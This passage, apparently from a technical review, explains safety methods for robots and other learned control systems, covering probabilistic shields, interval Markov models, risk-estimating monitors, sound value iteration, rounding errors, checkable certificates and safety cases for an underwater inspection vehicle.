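Such a guarantee covers every version on the list, but not a labyrinth that differs from all of them. A real sensor might also produce an observation that the model excludes. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) assumes that designers specify actions only for observations that are possible in their model. A robot designed this way needs a fallback, such as stopping, for any other observation, and the engineer has to check that the fallback is safe.

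### Shields

A shield blocks the learned policy's most dangerous actions but otherwise leaves it in control, whereas extraction replaces the policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen and colleagues (2020) compute the shield from an MDP that contains only what matters for safety. For the labyrinth, the MDP would include the robots' positions but not the battery level.

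The algorithm first calculates, for every state s and action a, the probability of a collision within h steps if the robot takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible:

r(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t), summed over next states t.

Here x(t) is the smallest collision probability that any policy can achieve from t in the remaining h − 1 steps, or 1 if t is a collision. The shield stores these risks in a table. Before each action, it looks up the current state and removes the actions that are too risky. The learned policy then chooses among the rest.

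Suppose that another robot is approaching a crossing. Driving straight on has a risk of 0.20, turning right 0.02 and waiting 0.01. A shield with a fixed limit of 0.05 blocks only driving straight on. But if the crossing is crowded and the risks are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, the same limit blocks everything. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. The shield allows action a if

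δ · r(s, a) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in s,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. With δ = 0.5, the robot may take up to twice the smallest risk. At both crossings, it may turn right or wait but not drive straight on.

They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on a simulation of service robots. The learning programs needed far fewer training runs with a shield than without one, because they did not have to learn about the worst actions by trying them. The shield also protected the programs during training, when a learned policy is most erratic.

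A shield that limits the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk over a journey. The risk calculation for each action assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the policy may choose another risky action at the next crossing. If it takes a 1% chance of a collision at each of 100 crossings, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An engineer can bound the total risk by deleting the blocked actions from the MDP and computing the maximum collision probability in the resulting model. In the model, this bound holds for every policy the shield allows, including one that is still learning.

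The table of risks is useful only if the robot knows which state it is in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr et al., 2023) describes a shield that keeps track of all the states the robot could be in. It allows an action only if the robot can still be certain of avoiding disaster afterwards, whichever of those states it is in. In experiments, the shield kept the robots safe during training and could also help them learn faster and better. Some trained policies remained safe even after the researchers switched the shield off, although the guarantee no longer applied.

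A shield that requires certainty can forbid actions that are very likely to be safe. In the grid example, after three attempts to move right, the robot has a 0.001 probability of still being in the first cell. Moving left from there would probably take it off the grid, so the shield would forbid moving left. In some situations, no action is certain to be safe, and the engineer then has to accept some risk.

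If the model is wrong, the two kinds of shield fail in different ways. A shield based on probabilities may allow an action with a calculated risk of 0.02 when the true risk is 0.08. It may also block a safe action and force the robot to take a more dangerous one. The shield of Carr and colleagues does not depend on the exact probabilities, but its model must include every possible transition. If the other robots can reverse but the model includes only their forward moves, the shield may send the robot into a corridor where it gets hit. Neither kind of shield can detect such an error by itself.

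### From counts to intervals

Engineers can guard against wrong probabilities by replacing them with ranges estimated from data. Suppose that they have observed a state and action n times, and that k of these led to a particular next state. The estimate of the transition probability is k/n. Solving the earlier formula for the number of simulated runs for the error instead gives Hoeffding's margin:

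ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The true probability lies within ε of k/n with confidence 1 − δ. For 1,000 observations and 99% confidence, the margin ε is √(5.298/2,000) ≈ 0.051.

A model has many transitions, so the engineer again divides δ by the number of intervals to be 99% confident in all of them at once. With 1,000 observations from each state and action, the margin grows to 0.070 for 100 transitions and 0.085 for 10,000. The margin is much larger for states that the robot seldom visits. For a state seen only ten times in a model with 10,000 transitions, it is about 0.85, so the engineer learns almost nothing about what happens there.

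The intervals then go into an interval MDP, and the model checker computes the worst result that they allow. Suppose the labyrinth has five crossings, each with its own pattern of traffic. At each, engineers observe 1,000 passages and count 20 collisions with dummy robots. The measured rate is 0.02, and the margin for five intervals at 99% overall confidence is 0.059. Each collision probability could therefore be as high as 0.079. If the robot passes all five crossings, the results are

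with the measured rates: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

with the upper limits: 1 − 0.921⁵ ≈ 0.34.

The engineer can be 99% confident that the robot's collision probability is at most 0.34, provided that the observed passages were independent and represent the traffic the robot will meet. Most of the gap between this bound and 0.10 reflects a lack of data. With 100,000 passages at each crossing, the same method would reduce the bound to about 0.12. Clopper-Pearson intervals would give a bound of about 0.175 with the original 1,000 passages per crossing.

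A shield can use the same intervals. If an action's estimated risk is 0.04 but the interval extends to 0.09, a shield with a limit of 0.05 should block it. More data might later narrow the interval enough for the shield to allow the action, so better information can make the robot less cautious without making it less safe.

Badings and colleagues apply this idea to machines that move continuously, such as drones in gusty wind. They divide the space into regions and use samples of the disturbance to estimate the probability of moving between regions. If the same kind of wind acts everywhere, one set of samples can serve every region, which avoids the problem of seldom-visited states. They then choose a controller for the resulting interval MDP, and the controller's guaranteed probability of success applies to the continuous system at the stated confidence. The method assumes that the samples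 are independent and have the same distribution as the wind in operation, but that distribution need not be a bell curve.

### Monitors that estimate risk

A monitor estimates the current risk from the observations and raises an alarm if the risk is too high, leaving another program or a person to intervene. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway that ground vehicles may cross. The aircraft's cameras show roughly where the vehicles are, and the monitor must estimate whether one will come too close during the landing.

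The model is an interval hidden Markov model, a Markov chain with hidden states, uncertain observations and ranges for its transition probabilities. For each series of observations, the monitor reports the highest probability of a violation within the next h steps across all models that fit within the ranges. There are infinitely many such models, but a model checker can compute this probability in time polynomial in the length of the series.

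A calculation with one observation shows the effect. Suppose that a vehicle is on the runway in 10% to 20% of approaches, with a best estimate of 15%. The camera reports "clear" with probability 0.2 when a vehicle is there and 0.9 when the runway is empty. After a report of "clear", the probability that a vehicle is on the runway is

with the best estimate: 0.15 · 0.2 / (0.15 · 0.2 + 0.85 · 0.9) ≈ 0.038

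with the upper limit: 0.20 · 0.2 / (0.20 · 0.2 + 0.80 · 0.9) ≈ 0.053.

With an alarm limit of 0.05, the cautious monitor would raise an alarm, but a monitor that used only the best estimate would not.

Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, their monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor, which would use the exact model and the same observations. Even an ideal monitor can be wrong about a particular landing, because the cameras do not capture everything.

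They learn the ranges from recorded runs in which the true states are known, such as simulations. Each transition begins with a wide range, from l to u, and a number w that says how many observations this range is worth. If a state then occurs N times and k of these lead to the transition in question, the new range is

from (w·l + k) / (w + N) to (w·u + k) / (w + N).

Suppose the first range is 0.01 to 0.99, w is 20, and 30 of 100 observations lead to the transition. The new range is then 0.25 to 0.42. If later data fall outside the current range, the method gives the old range less weight, so the new data can change the range more quickly.

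The researchers prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of observations grows without limit, but they give no confidence level for a finite number. The width of the ranges also depends on the engineer's choice of w. In the example, setting w to 2 instead of 20 gives a range of 0.294 to 0.314, but a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data runs from 0.21 to 0.40. The true probability could easily lie outside the narrower range, and the proof that the monitor is cautious would then not apply. Hoeffding or Clopper-Pearson intervals would provide a stated confidence but cause more false alarms. One of the airport models has 5,557 transitions, so even 1,000 observations of each state would leave Hoeffding margins of 0.083.

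The method finds series of observations that give a wide range of possible risks and runs more simulations around them, because that is where data are most needed. In a version of a problem with two robots, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states. It made little difference on one of the airport models.

Skurka and colleagues compared their cautious monitor with one that learned a single probability for each transition. In a problem with 1,001 states, where one robot observes another, the single-probability monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the series, though usually by little. The cautious monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference was greater in a test they designed to contain very rare situations, where the single-probability monitor had so few examples to learn from that it sometimes reported a low risk when the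 true risk was high. Two monitors that learned directly from the observations, without a Markov model, were less accurate than the cautious monitor.

The cautious monitor took about 20 milliseconds per estimate on a problem with 2,161 states, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the single-probability monitor. That is fast enough for many robots, but the method was hard to scale up. On an airport model with 10,760 states, none of the monitors came close to the ideal one, and a run on a model with about twice as many states did not finish within 12 hours.

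The proofs also require the engineer to know which states and transitions exist. When the researchers withheld some variables in a test based on snakes and ladders, even the cautious monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. A labyrinth robot could have the same problem if the other robots slow down when their batteries are low and the model omits battery charge. Collecting more runs would narrow the ranges around an average over full and empty batteries, but that average could be wrong for the robot approaching now.

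## When the model checker returns a wrong probability

A computed probability can be wrong because of the model checker as well as the model. For about a decade, the leading model checkers used a stopping rule that could give badly wrong answers even for correct models. Researchers have since fixed this rule, dealt with rounding errors in the underlying arithmetic, and begun to prove the software correct.

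### Stopping too early

In a model with loops, value iteration gets closer to the answer with each round but never reaches it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. The usual rule was to stop once a round changed every value by less than a threshold, typically one millionth.

Consider a robot that in each cycle reaches its goal with probability 0.0005, breaks down with probability 0.0005 and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability x of ever reaching the goal satisfies

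x = 0.0005 + 0.999 · x,

which gives x = 0.5. Value iteration begins at 0, and its first round gives 0.0005. With a threshold of 0.001, this change is small enough for the program to stop, and it returns 0.0005, a thousandth of the true value.

A smaller threshold reduces the error but still leaves it much larger than the threshold. After k rounds the value is 0.5 · (1 − 0.999ᵏ), so the remaining error is 0.5 · 0.999ᵏ. The latest change was 0.0005 · 0.999ᵏ⁻¹, so the error is always 999 times the latest change. With a threshold of one in a million, the program stops after 6,213 rounds at 0.4990, and the error is still about 0.001.

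The value after k rounds is the probability of reaching the target within k steps, so value iteration always errs by underestimating. An underestimate is cautious when the target is a goal, but it understates the danger when the target is a crash.

In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) found the same problem in PRISM and Storm. They used a small MDP in which the best policy reaches the target with probability 0.75. With a threshold of one in a million, both programs returned 0.7248. A threshold a hundred times smaller improved this to 0.7497, but neither program indicated how large the error was.

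Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, credits Haddad and Monmege with demonstrating the flaw in 2014, although Wimmer and colleagues had mentioned it in more general terms in 2008. The flaw also affects models that were not designed to expose it. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, ran value iteration on 94 benchmark problems and found occasional wrong results, though they do not say how many. Wrong results were more common for expected costs than for probabilities.

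In a 2020 competition, the model checker mcsta used a stricter stopping rule, iterating until the stored values stopped changing altogether. Hartmanns reports that in 9 of the 44 problems it attempted this way, the answer still missed the true value by more than the permitted error. A user could not tell these answers from the accurate ones.

### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration, which runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The true probability always lies between the two values. For the robot, the first round gives 0.0005 and 0.9995, which correctly shows that almost nothing is known yet. The gap after k rounds is 0.999ᵏ. The program stops when the gap is less than twice the permitted error and returns the midpoint. Limiting the error to one in a million takes 13,116 rounds.

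The method stores two values for each state instead of one, and it can be slow. PRISM and Storm each needed about 300,000 rounds for Quatmann and Katoen's small example. A model with only 41 states, built to expose the stopping problem, takes seven million rounds.

Open choices cause a further difficulty. Suppose that a robot at a crossing can wait, which changes nothing, or go, which reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends in failure. The equation for the best policy is

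x = max(x, 0.3).

The true answer is 0.3, because a robot that waits forever never reaches the goal. But every number from 0.3 to 1 solves the equation, and an iteration that starts at 1 stays there. Interval iteration therefore has to find each group of states in which a policy could stay forever, called an end component, and merge it into a single state, removing the internal moves. This takes extra memory, and memory often limits the size of a model.

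Expected costs also have no obvious upper starting value, since a cost can be arbitrarily large. In 2017, Baier and colleagues published a way to compute one. Hartmanns and Kaminski found that the computed value tends to be far too high, so the iteration needs many rounds to bring it down.

Sound value iteration, which Quatmann and Katoen introduced in 2018, calculates its upper bound along the way. For each undecided state, it tracks the probability x of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability y of still being undecided after k steps. Let u be the highest true probability of reaching the goal from any undecided state. A system that starts in that state either reaches the goal within k steps, fails, or is in an undecided state from which its chance is at most u. In a Markov chain, this gives

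u ≤ x + y · u, so u ≤ x / (1 − y).

The state with the highest probability is unknown, so the program uses the largest such ratio over all undecided states as an upper bound. The smallest ratio gives a lower bound. For the robot, the ratio after one round is 0.0005 / (1 − 0.999) = 0.5. There is only one undecided state, so both bounds equal 0.5 and the program stops.

Larger models usually take more rounds, but the bounds are still tighter than those from interval iteration. If the ratios range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the system has a 10% chance of still being undecided, the undecided runs add between 0.04 and 0.06 to the answer. Interval iteration starting from 0 and 1 would allow anything from 0 to 0.10.

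In an MDP, the program must also allow for policies other than the one it is following. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.5, but the ratios after two rounds would give an upper bound of only 0.29. The algorithm avoids this mistake by calculating how far it can lower the bound before a different action might become better. Here it lowers the bound only to 0.75 and continues iterating.

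On 130 benchmark problems, sound value iteration was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average, with the largest gains on problems that needed many rounds. The original method still required removing end components. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) extended it to models that contain them and to two-player games.

Optimistic value iteration takes advantage of the fact that ordinary value iteration usually gives good answers. It runs ordinary value iteration until the changes are small, then adds a small margin to every value. To test whether the results are upper bounds, it applies the equations once more. If no value rises, all of them are upper bounds.

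For the robot, a candidate of 0.6 passes, because 0.0005 + 0.999 · 0.6 = 0.5999. A candidate of 0.4 fails, because it rises to 0.4001. After a failure, the program reduces its threshold, runs more rounds of ordinary value iteration and tries again. The test can also work when end components are present. At the crossing, a candidate of 0.31 stays at 0.31, which is enough to prove that the true answer is no higher.

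Hartmanns and Kaminski report that in most cases their method took less than 50% more time than ordinary value iteration. On many of the problems where it took much longer, ordinary value iteration had given a wrong answer. When all methods started from the same prepared model, theirs was usually faster than both interval iteration and sound value iteration. In theory, it may never find a candidate that passes, but it finished on every benchmark they tried.

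### Rounding errors

These guarantees assume exact arithmetic. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits (equivalent to about 16 decimal digits in the usual double precision) and so cannot store even 1/10 exactly. During the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery measured time by multiplying a counter by a rounded value of 1/10. After 100 hours, the accumulated error made its calculated position for an incoming missile wrong by more than half a kilometre. The battery failed to intercept the missile, and 28 people died.

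The effect of rounding is easier to see in the robot example if the program rounds more coarsely, to four decimal places. Starting from 0, value iteration reaches 0.4500. The next exact value would be 0.45005, which is halfway between two storable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 0.4500. The value then stays there, although the true answer is 0.5. Double precision makes such errors much smaller, but value iteration can still get stuck too early if the values change slowly enough, as happened with mcsta in the competition.

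Rounding can also reverse a verdict. Hartmanns tested a small Markov chain in which the probability of reaching a certain state is 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸, and checked whether it was at most 0.5. The correct result is "false", but 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸ rounds to 0.5 in double precision. PRISM and Storm both returned "true" with their default settings. Storm still returned "true" with its sound method, as did mcsta with interval iteration. PRISM and Storm returned the correct result with exact fractions, but this is practical only for relatively small models.

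Although a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ would not matter to most safety engineers, Hartmanns points out that tiny differences in one part of a model can have large effects elsewhere. For example, a random walk equally likely to go forwards or backwards behaves very differently in the long run from one with even a slight bias.

His remedy uses a feature of modern processors that lets a program choose the direction of rounding. Interval iteration rounds every calculation for the lower bound down and every calculation for the upper bound up. It rounds the model's own probabilities the same way when converting them to floating-point numbers. With four decimal places, the robot's bounds stop at 0.4001 and 0.5999. They are further apart than the permitted error, but the true value certainly lies between them. The program reports both numbers and returns "unknown" if a threshold falls between them, as it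 did for the chain that had produced the wrong verdicts.

The slowdown depends on the processor. On one Intel laptop, using the processor's own instructions to switch the rounding direction for each state roughly doubled the running time. Updating all the lower bounds before the upper ones made the time spent switching negligible, though this order was sometimes slower in itself. On newer processors, the program can specify the direction within each instruction, which removed almost all the overhead.

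Most programming languages do not give access to these rounding modes, and even a C compiler can undo the protection. If a program performs the same calculation twice, the compiler may reuse the first result even though the program changed the rounding direction in between. Hartmanns inspected the compiled machine code to check that this had not happened.

### Certificates that a small program can check

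Programming mistakes remain possible even with a sound method and correct rounding. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration had an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that mcsta's interval iteration for expected costs diverged on some inputs.

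One solution is for the model checker to accompany each result with a certificate that a much simpler program can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents such certificates for the largest and smallest probabilities and expected rewards in any finite MDP.

For an upper bound, the certificate is a list with one number for each state, and the checker applies the same test as optimistic value iteration. If the list gives 0.501 for the robot, the checker calculates 0.0005 + 0.999 · 0.501 = 0.500999. This is no higher than 0.501, so the bound is valid. The check does not depend on how the model checker found the number.

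A lower bound needs more evidence, because a false one can pass the reverse test. The robot's value of 0.499 passes because applying the equation raises it to 0.499001. But at the crossing, a false lower bound of 0.9 also passes, because max(0.9, 0.3) = 0.9. The 0.9 in the maximum comes from waiting, which never brings the robot to its goal.

The certificate therefore includes a second number, the rank, for each state. The rank shows that the goal is a finite number of steps away:

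- The goal has rank 0.
- Any other state must have a rank at least one higher than the lowest rank among the states it can move to.
- A state with a claimed probability above 0 must have a finite rank.

For a lower bound on the largest probability, the checker considers only actions that support the claimed value. If the claimed value is 0.9, only waiting supports it, and waiting leads back to the same state. The state's rank would then have to be at least one higher than itself, which is impossible for a finite number, so the checker rejects the claim. If the claimed value is 0.29, going supports it and can reach the goal in one step, so the state can have rank 1 and the checker accepts the bound. For a lower bound on the smallest probability, the rank has to work for every action, since any policy might be the one that gives the smallest probability.

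The checker uses exact fractions, so many results from ordinary floating-point interval iteration fail its test because of rounding, even when they are close to the correct values. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced these failures by combining directed rounding with a small change to the iteration, in which each new value includes 5% of the old one. They also produced certificates with an exact algorithm, which was faster than its reputation suggested.

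Together, these two approaches certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems within a limit of 15 minutes per run. Producing a certificate typically made interval iteration take 1.5 to 4 times as long, and usually less than doubled the running time of the exact algorithm. Checking the certificate with the separate verified program roughly doubled the total time. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute to certify, but runs on models with more than ten million states usually timed out. The Bluetooth model mentioned earlier has more than ten billion states, far beyond this range.

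While adding the certificates to Storm, Chatterjee and colleagues found mistakes in their own code because the checker rejected the code's results.

### Programs proved correct

A checker could contain mistakes too, so Chatterjee and colleagues proved theirs correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people write mathematical proofs and the computer verifies every step. A small part of the program, the kernel, enforces the rules of logic. Mistakes in the rest of Isabelle may block a valid proof, but the kernel will not accept a flawed one.

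Kohlen and colleagues used Isabelle to verify interval iteration itself. They first proved that the method works with real numbers. They then replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers that are always rounded down or always rounded up. They also replaced the mathematical description of the model with the arrays that mcsta uses. At each stage, they proved that the more detailed version still meets the original specification. This process produced code in LLVM, an intermediate language that compilers translate into machine code. They built the code into mcsta and report that it is competitive in speed with existing tools.

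Writing the proof for a computer to check also exposed gaps in the published mathematics. For one step, Haddad and Monmege had claimed without details that every policy in the simplified model has a counterpart in the original with the same probability. Kohlen and colleagues replaced this claim with a simpler and more precise argument.

Their theorem about the finished program guarantees that its two numbers enclose the true probability. It does not guarantee that the numbers will be close together. They proved this only for real numbers, where the gap after n · I steps is at most

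(1 − η^I)ⁿ.

Here η is the smallest transition probability in the model, and I is a number of steps within which every state has some chance of reaching an outcome under any policy. For the robot, η is 0.0005 and I is 1, so the formula guarantees the required precision after about 26,200 steps, twice as many as it actually takes. With η = 0.1 and I = 10, the formula would require more than a trillion steps. Kohlen and colleagues note that most models converge much faster than this. With floating-point numbers, the bounds might stop converging while they are still too far apart to be useful, but the user would see the gap.

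A proof that a program is correct covers every run, but it applies to only one version of one algorithm, so developers who speed up the code have to extend the proof. A certificate can come from any algorithm, even an unverified one, but it covers only a single result. If the algorithm is faulty, the checker rejects the certificate, and the engineer has no certified answer until someone fixes the algorithm.

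### What an engineer still has to trust

Neither method can detect a mistake in the model. If an engineer enters the camera's miss rate as 0.01 instead of 0.1, the calculated crash probability for the brake with independent looks becomes one in a million instead of one in a thousand, and its certificate is still valid. The software that turns a model description into states and transitions could also introduce errors. Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify this step, or the code that writes and reads the certificate files. Engineers can reduce the risk of translation errors by building the model with two independent tools and comparing the results, but both tools would reproduce the wrong miss rate.

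The property can also be wrong. In the brake model that leaves the light conditions open, an engineer who asks for the smallest crash probability instead of the largest gets 0.001 instead of 0.027. The certificate would confirm 0.001 because it is the correct minimum, even though the safety requirement concerns the maximum. Someone who understands the requirement therefore has to read the formula and check which states carry the label "crash".

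The proofs depend on Isabelle's kernel and on definitions that people wrote, such as what an MDP is and how floating-point numbers behave. If one of these definitions differed from what engineers mean or from what processors do, the theorem would be true but would not apply to the program. The compiler also has to translate the verified code correctly, including its rounding instructions.

Finally, the processor has to calculate as its manual describes. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers when it divided certain numbers. Certificates make such faults easier to catch, because a regulator or customer can repeat the check on a different processor, using a checker built with a different compiler.

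## Safety cases and certification rules

A certificate can show that a probability follows from a model, but someone still has to decide whether to deploy the system. In many industries, the developer sets out the reasons for deploying it in a safety case, which a regulator or independent assessor examines. UK regulation, for example, requires safety cases for nuclear installations.

A safety case starts with a claim such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe for inspecting pipelines at this site". An argument breaks the claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. "Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so one step usually replaces it with a list of requirements and explains why meeting them would be enough. Another step may calculate the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of components. A result from a model checker or a statistical test supports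 a claim near the bottom of this structure, and every step above it also needs a justification.

### An underwater inspection vehicle

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) develops part of a safety case for a small unmanned submarine. In a simulated water tank, the vehicle follows a route, inspects objects such as pipes and gas tanks, and returns to a docking cage. A neural network, YOLOv3, recognises the objects in camera images. The vehicle must find every object on its list, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from the objects it inspects and dock safely.

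The analysis starts with a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. A team of experts takes each data flow in the design and asks what would happen if the value were late, wrong or missing. If the network mislabels an object, for instance, the vehicle may navigate erratically and come too close to it. The team then puts such chains of events into a fault tree.

Engineers can use the fault tree in reverse to find how reliable the network has to be. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to come too close on at most one mission in 10,000, and does so only if the network misidentifies an object and the sonar then gives no warning. If the sonar fails to warn after 1% of misidentifications, the network can misidentify an object on at most one mission in 100.

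The figure of one in 10,000 needs a justification. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they note that this data may be lacking and urge the industry to collect it. Regulators use similar comparisons elsewhere. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and UK regulators expect developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The underwater study sets no numerical target, so it shows how to build the safety argument but not whether the vehicle is safe enough.

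### Weighting errors by use

To estimate how often the network fails, Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells. The probability of misclassifying the next random input is

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, summed over all cells i,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, according to the operational profile, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell.

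Three large cells are enough to show how this works. Suppose the network's error rates are the same at two sites, but the water is murkier at the second:

| Conditions | Error rate | Share of images at site A | Share of images at site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Murky water | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Murky and dark | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

At site A, λ = 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.0030 = 0.0057. At site B, it is 0.0006 + 0.0060 + 0.0300 = 0.0366, more than six times as high with the same network. A safety case for site A therefore does not carry over to site B.

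The actual method uses much smaller cells. Dong and colleagues demonstrate it on a test problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square as red or green. They measure how close together points of different colours lie, and choose cells small enough that each should contain only one colour. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. To estimate the operational profile, they replace each recorded point with a small hill of probability and add up the hills. They then draw random points from every cell and count the network's mistakes.

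Counting the network's mistakes requires knowing the right answer. If the recorded points in a cell all have the same label, the method applies that label to the whole cell. If their labels differ, it cautiously assumes that the network always fails there. Many cells contain no recorded points, and for these the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct.

The estimated failure probability, weighted by use, was 0.0049. The unweighted average over all cells was 0.0030. The weighted figure is higher because the network's mistakes cluster near the boundary between the colours, where many inputs also fall.

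Both figures are much lower than the network's error rate of 0.018 on ordinary test data. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the network is robust to small changes in its inputs. But if the test points came from the operational profile, their error rate would be a direct estimate of λ, so a figure almost four times lower needs more explanation. The rule for empty cells may account for part of the gap. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its majority answer is wrong too, and the method records no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

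The paper's upper confidence bound is also doubtful. The paper gives 0.004899 at the 97.5% level, but its formula and stated variance of 0.000004 give about 0.0088. The published bound would be right if 0.000004 were the standard deviation. An assessor would need to know whether that figure is the variance or the standard deviation, because only the published bound supports a claim that the failure probability is below 0.005.

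### Why images are harder

A colour image from the vehicle has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. Splitting each value into just two ranges would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells, and almost none would contain a recorded image. Dong and colleagues therefore train another network to compress each image to eight numbers, and estimate the operational profile from those. They then sample the images, test the classifier on small random changes to each one's pixels, and average the error rates, weighting common kinds of image more heavily.

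Dong and colleagues report results for two standard collections of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They compare ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to cause mistakes:

| Images and training | Error on test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
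| Digits, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the two measures rank the networks differently. The ordinary network makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images but many more when the pixels change slightly, so the choice depends on which changes occur in use. The method assumes that every small change to the pixels is equally likely, whereas a real camera is more likely to produce a shadow or a blur. Dong and colleagues say a safety case must justify this assumption.

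The weighting raises a further problem. The method assumes that the images were collected in proportion to how often they occur in use, so common kinds are already more numerous in the sample. Giving them extra weight counts their frequency twice. Suppose 90% of images are of a common kind with an error rate of 0.001 and 10% are of a rare kind with an error rate of 0.1. The true failure probability is 0.0109. In a representative sample of 100 images, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give

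(90 · 0.9 · 0.001 + 10 · 0.1 · 0.1) / (90 · 0.9 + 10 · 0.1) ≈ 0.0022,

only a fifth of the true value. When mistakes are concentrated in rare images, as is likely for a well-trained network, the estimate will be too low.

Adversarial training reduced the underwater vehicle's estimated failure probability, but it also reduced the network's average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.92 to 0.85. The largest drop was for the docking cage, from 0.91 to 0.71, which could make docking less safe even though the overall estimate improved. In another experiment, with a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, the score for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52. The researchers concluded that adversarial training can make a network less reliable if it reduces accuracy too much.

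A failure probability per image also has to be converted into one per mission. YOLOv3 can process up to 100 images a second, so with a failure probability of 0.001 it would make a mistake every ten seconds on average. Like TaxiNet's confusion matrix, λ does not show whether these mistakes would be isolated or come in long runs. The safety case covers only classification. It leaves for later work the arguments about how precisely the network locates objects, how soon it detects them and how well it tracks them.

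Dong and colleagues list several open questions: how to learn the operational profile from sparse data, how to establish the right answer for a new input, how inputs vary within a cell, and how to find rare mistakes on a limited budget. They doubt that any equally rigorous method makes weaker assumptions.

### Statistical guarantees with a monitor

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems with learned components need. Algorithms that prove properties of neural networks have difficulty with large ones, and even a successful proof does not cover conditions that nobody foresaw during development. Testing handles larger networks but can miss faults. Some test methods try to activate as many neurons as possible, but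 the share of neurons activated is only weakly related to the number of faults found.

They also reject the argument, which engineers sometimes use for conventional software, that a simple, carefully checked program may contain no faults. Mistakes in neural networks are too easy to find for that argument to apply. Some would remain even with perfect training, because people disagree about what certain images show.

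Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose guarantees of the form

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where err is the probability of a mistake, ε is the largest acceptable value and 1 − δ is the confidence level. To make such a guarantee achievable, they add a runtime monitor that can reject the network's decisions. The monitor groups recorded inputs by the activity they produce inside the network and draws a box around each group. It accepts a decision if the activity falls in a box where the network did well, and rejects it if the activity falls in a box where the network did badly.

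The guarantee requires measuring how often the network is wrong in the good boxes and how often a new input falls outside all the boxes. Suppose engineers check 2,000 new images that the monitor accepts and find no mistakes. The error rate for accepted images is then at most 0.23%, with 99% confidence. Suppose also that the monitor rejects 300 of 10,000 new images. Then at most about 3.4% of future images will get no usable decision, again with 99% confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 98% confidence.

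The images in this calculation must be new. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using the known points in each box, but if those points also determined where the box lies, the error rate will look too low. A very strict monitor could make the error rate almost zero by rejecting nearly everything, so the vehicle also needs a safe action to take when it has no decision. An underwater vehicle might stop and wait, but a car in fast traffic often can't.

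To extend the guarantee to the whole system, they would put the component's error bound into the formal requirement for the system. A single average error rate is enough if the network's mistakes are unrelated to failures elsewhere. Otherwise, they recommend a separate bound for each input. The underwater vehicle probably needs separate bounds, because it uses its stereo camera both to recognise objects and to detect obstacles, and murky water would impair both.

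Much of this is still a proposal. Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula that combines the two measurements to future work, and they do not apply the complete method to a system.

### Guards and prior confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer to rely on the learned component as little as possible. They argue that tests alone cannot show that a system meets the failure rates required of aircraft, for the reasons given in the freight train example. Engineers have nevertheless certified aircraft software successfully, because they understand how it works and have good reason to believe it contains few or no faults.

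A calculation shows how much this belief contributes. Suppose an engineer is 95% confident that a program has no faults, and the program then runs for n hours without failure. If it does have faults, let r be its failure rate. The probability of a failure in the next 10n hours is

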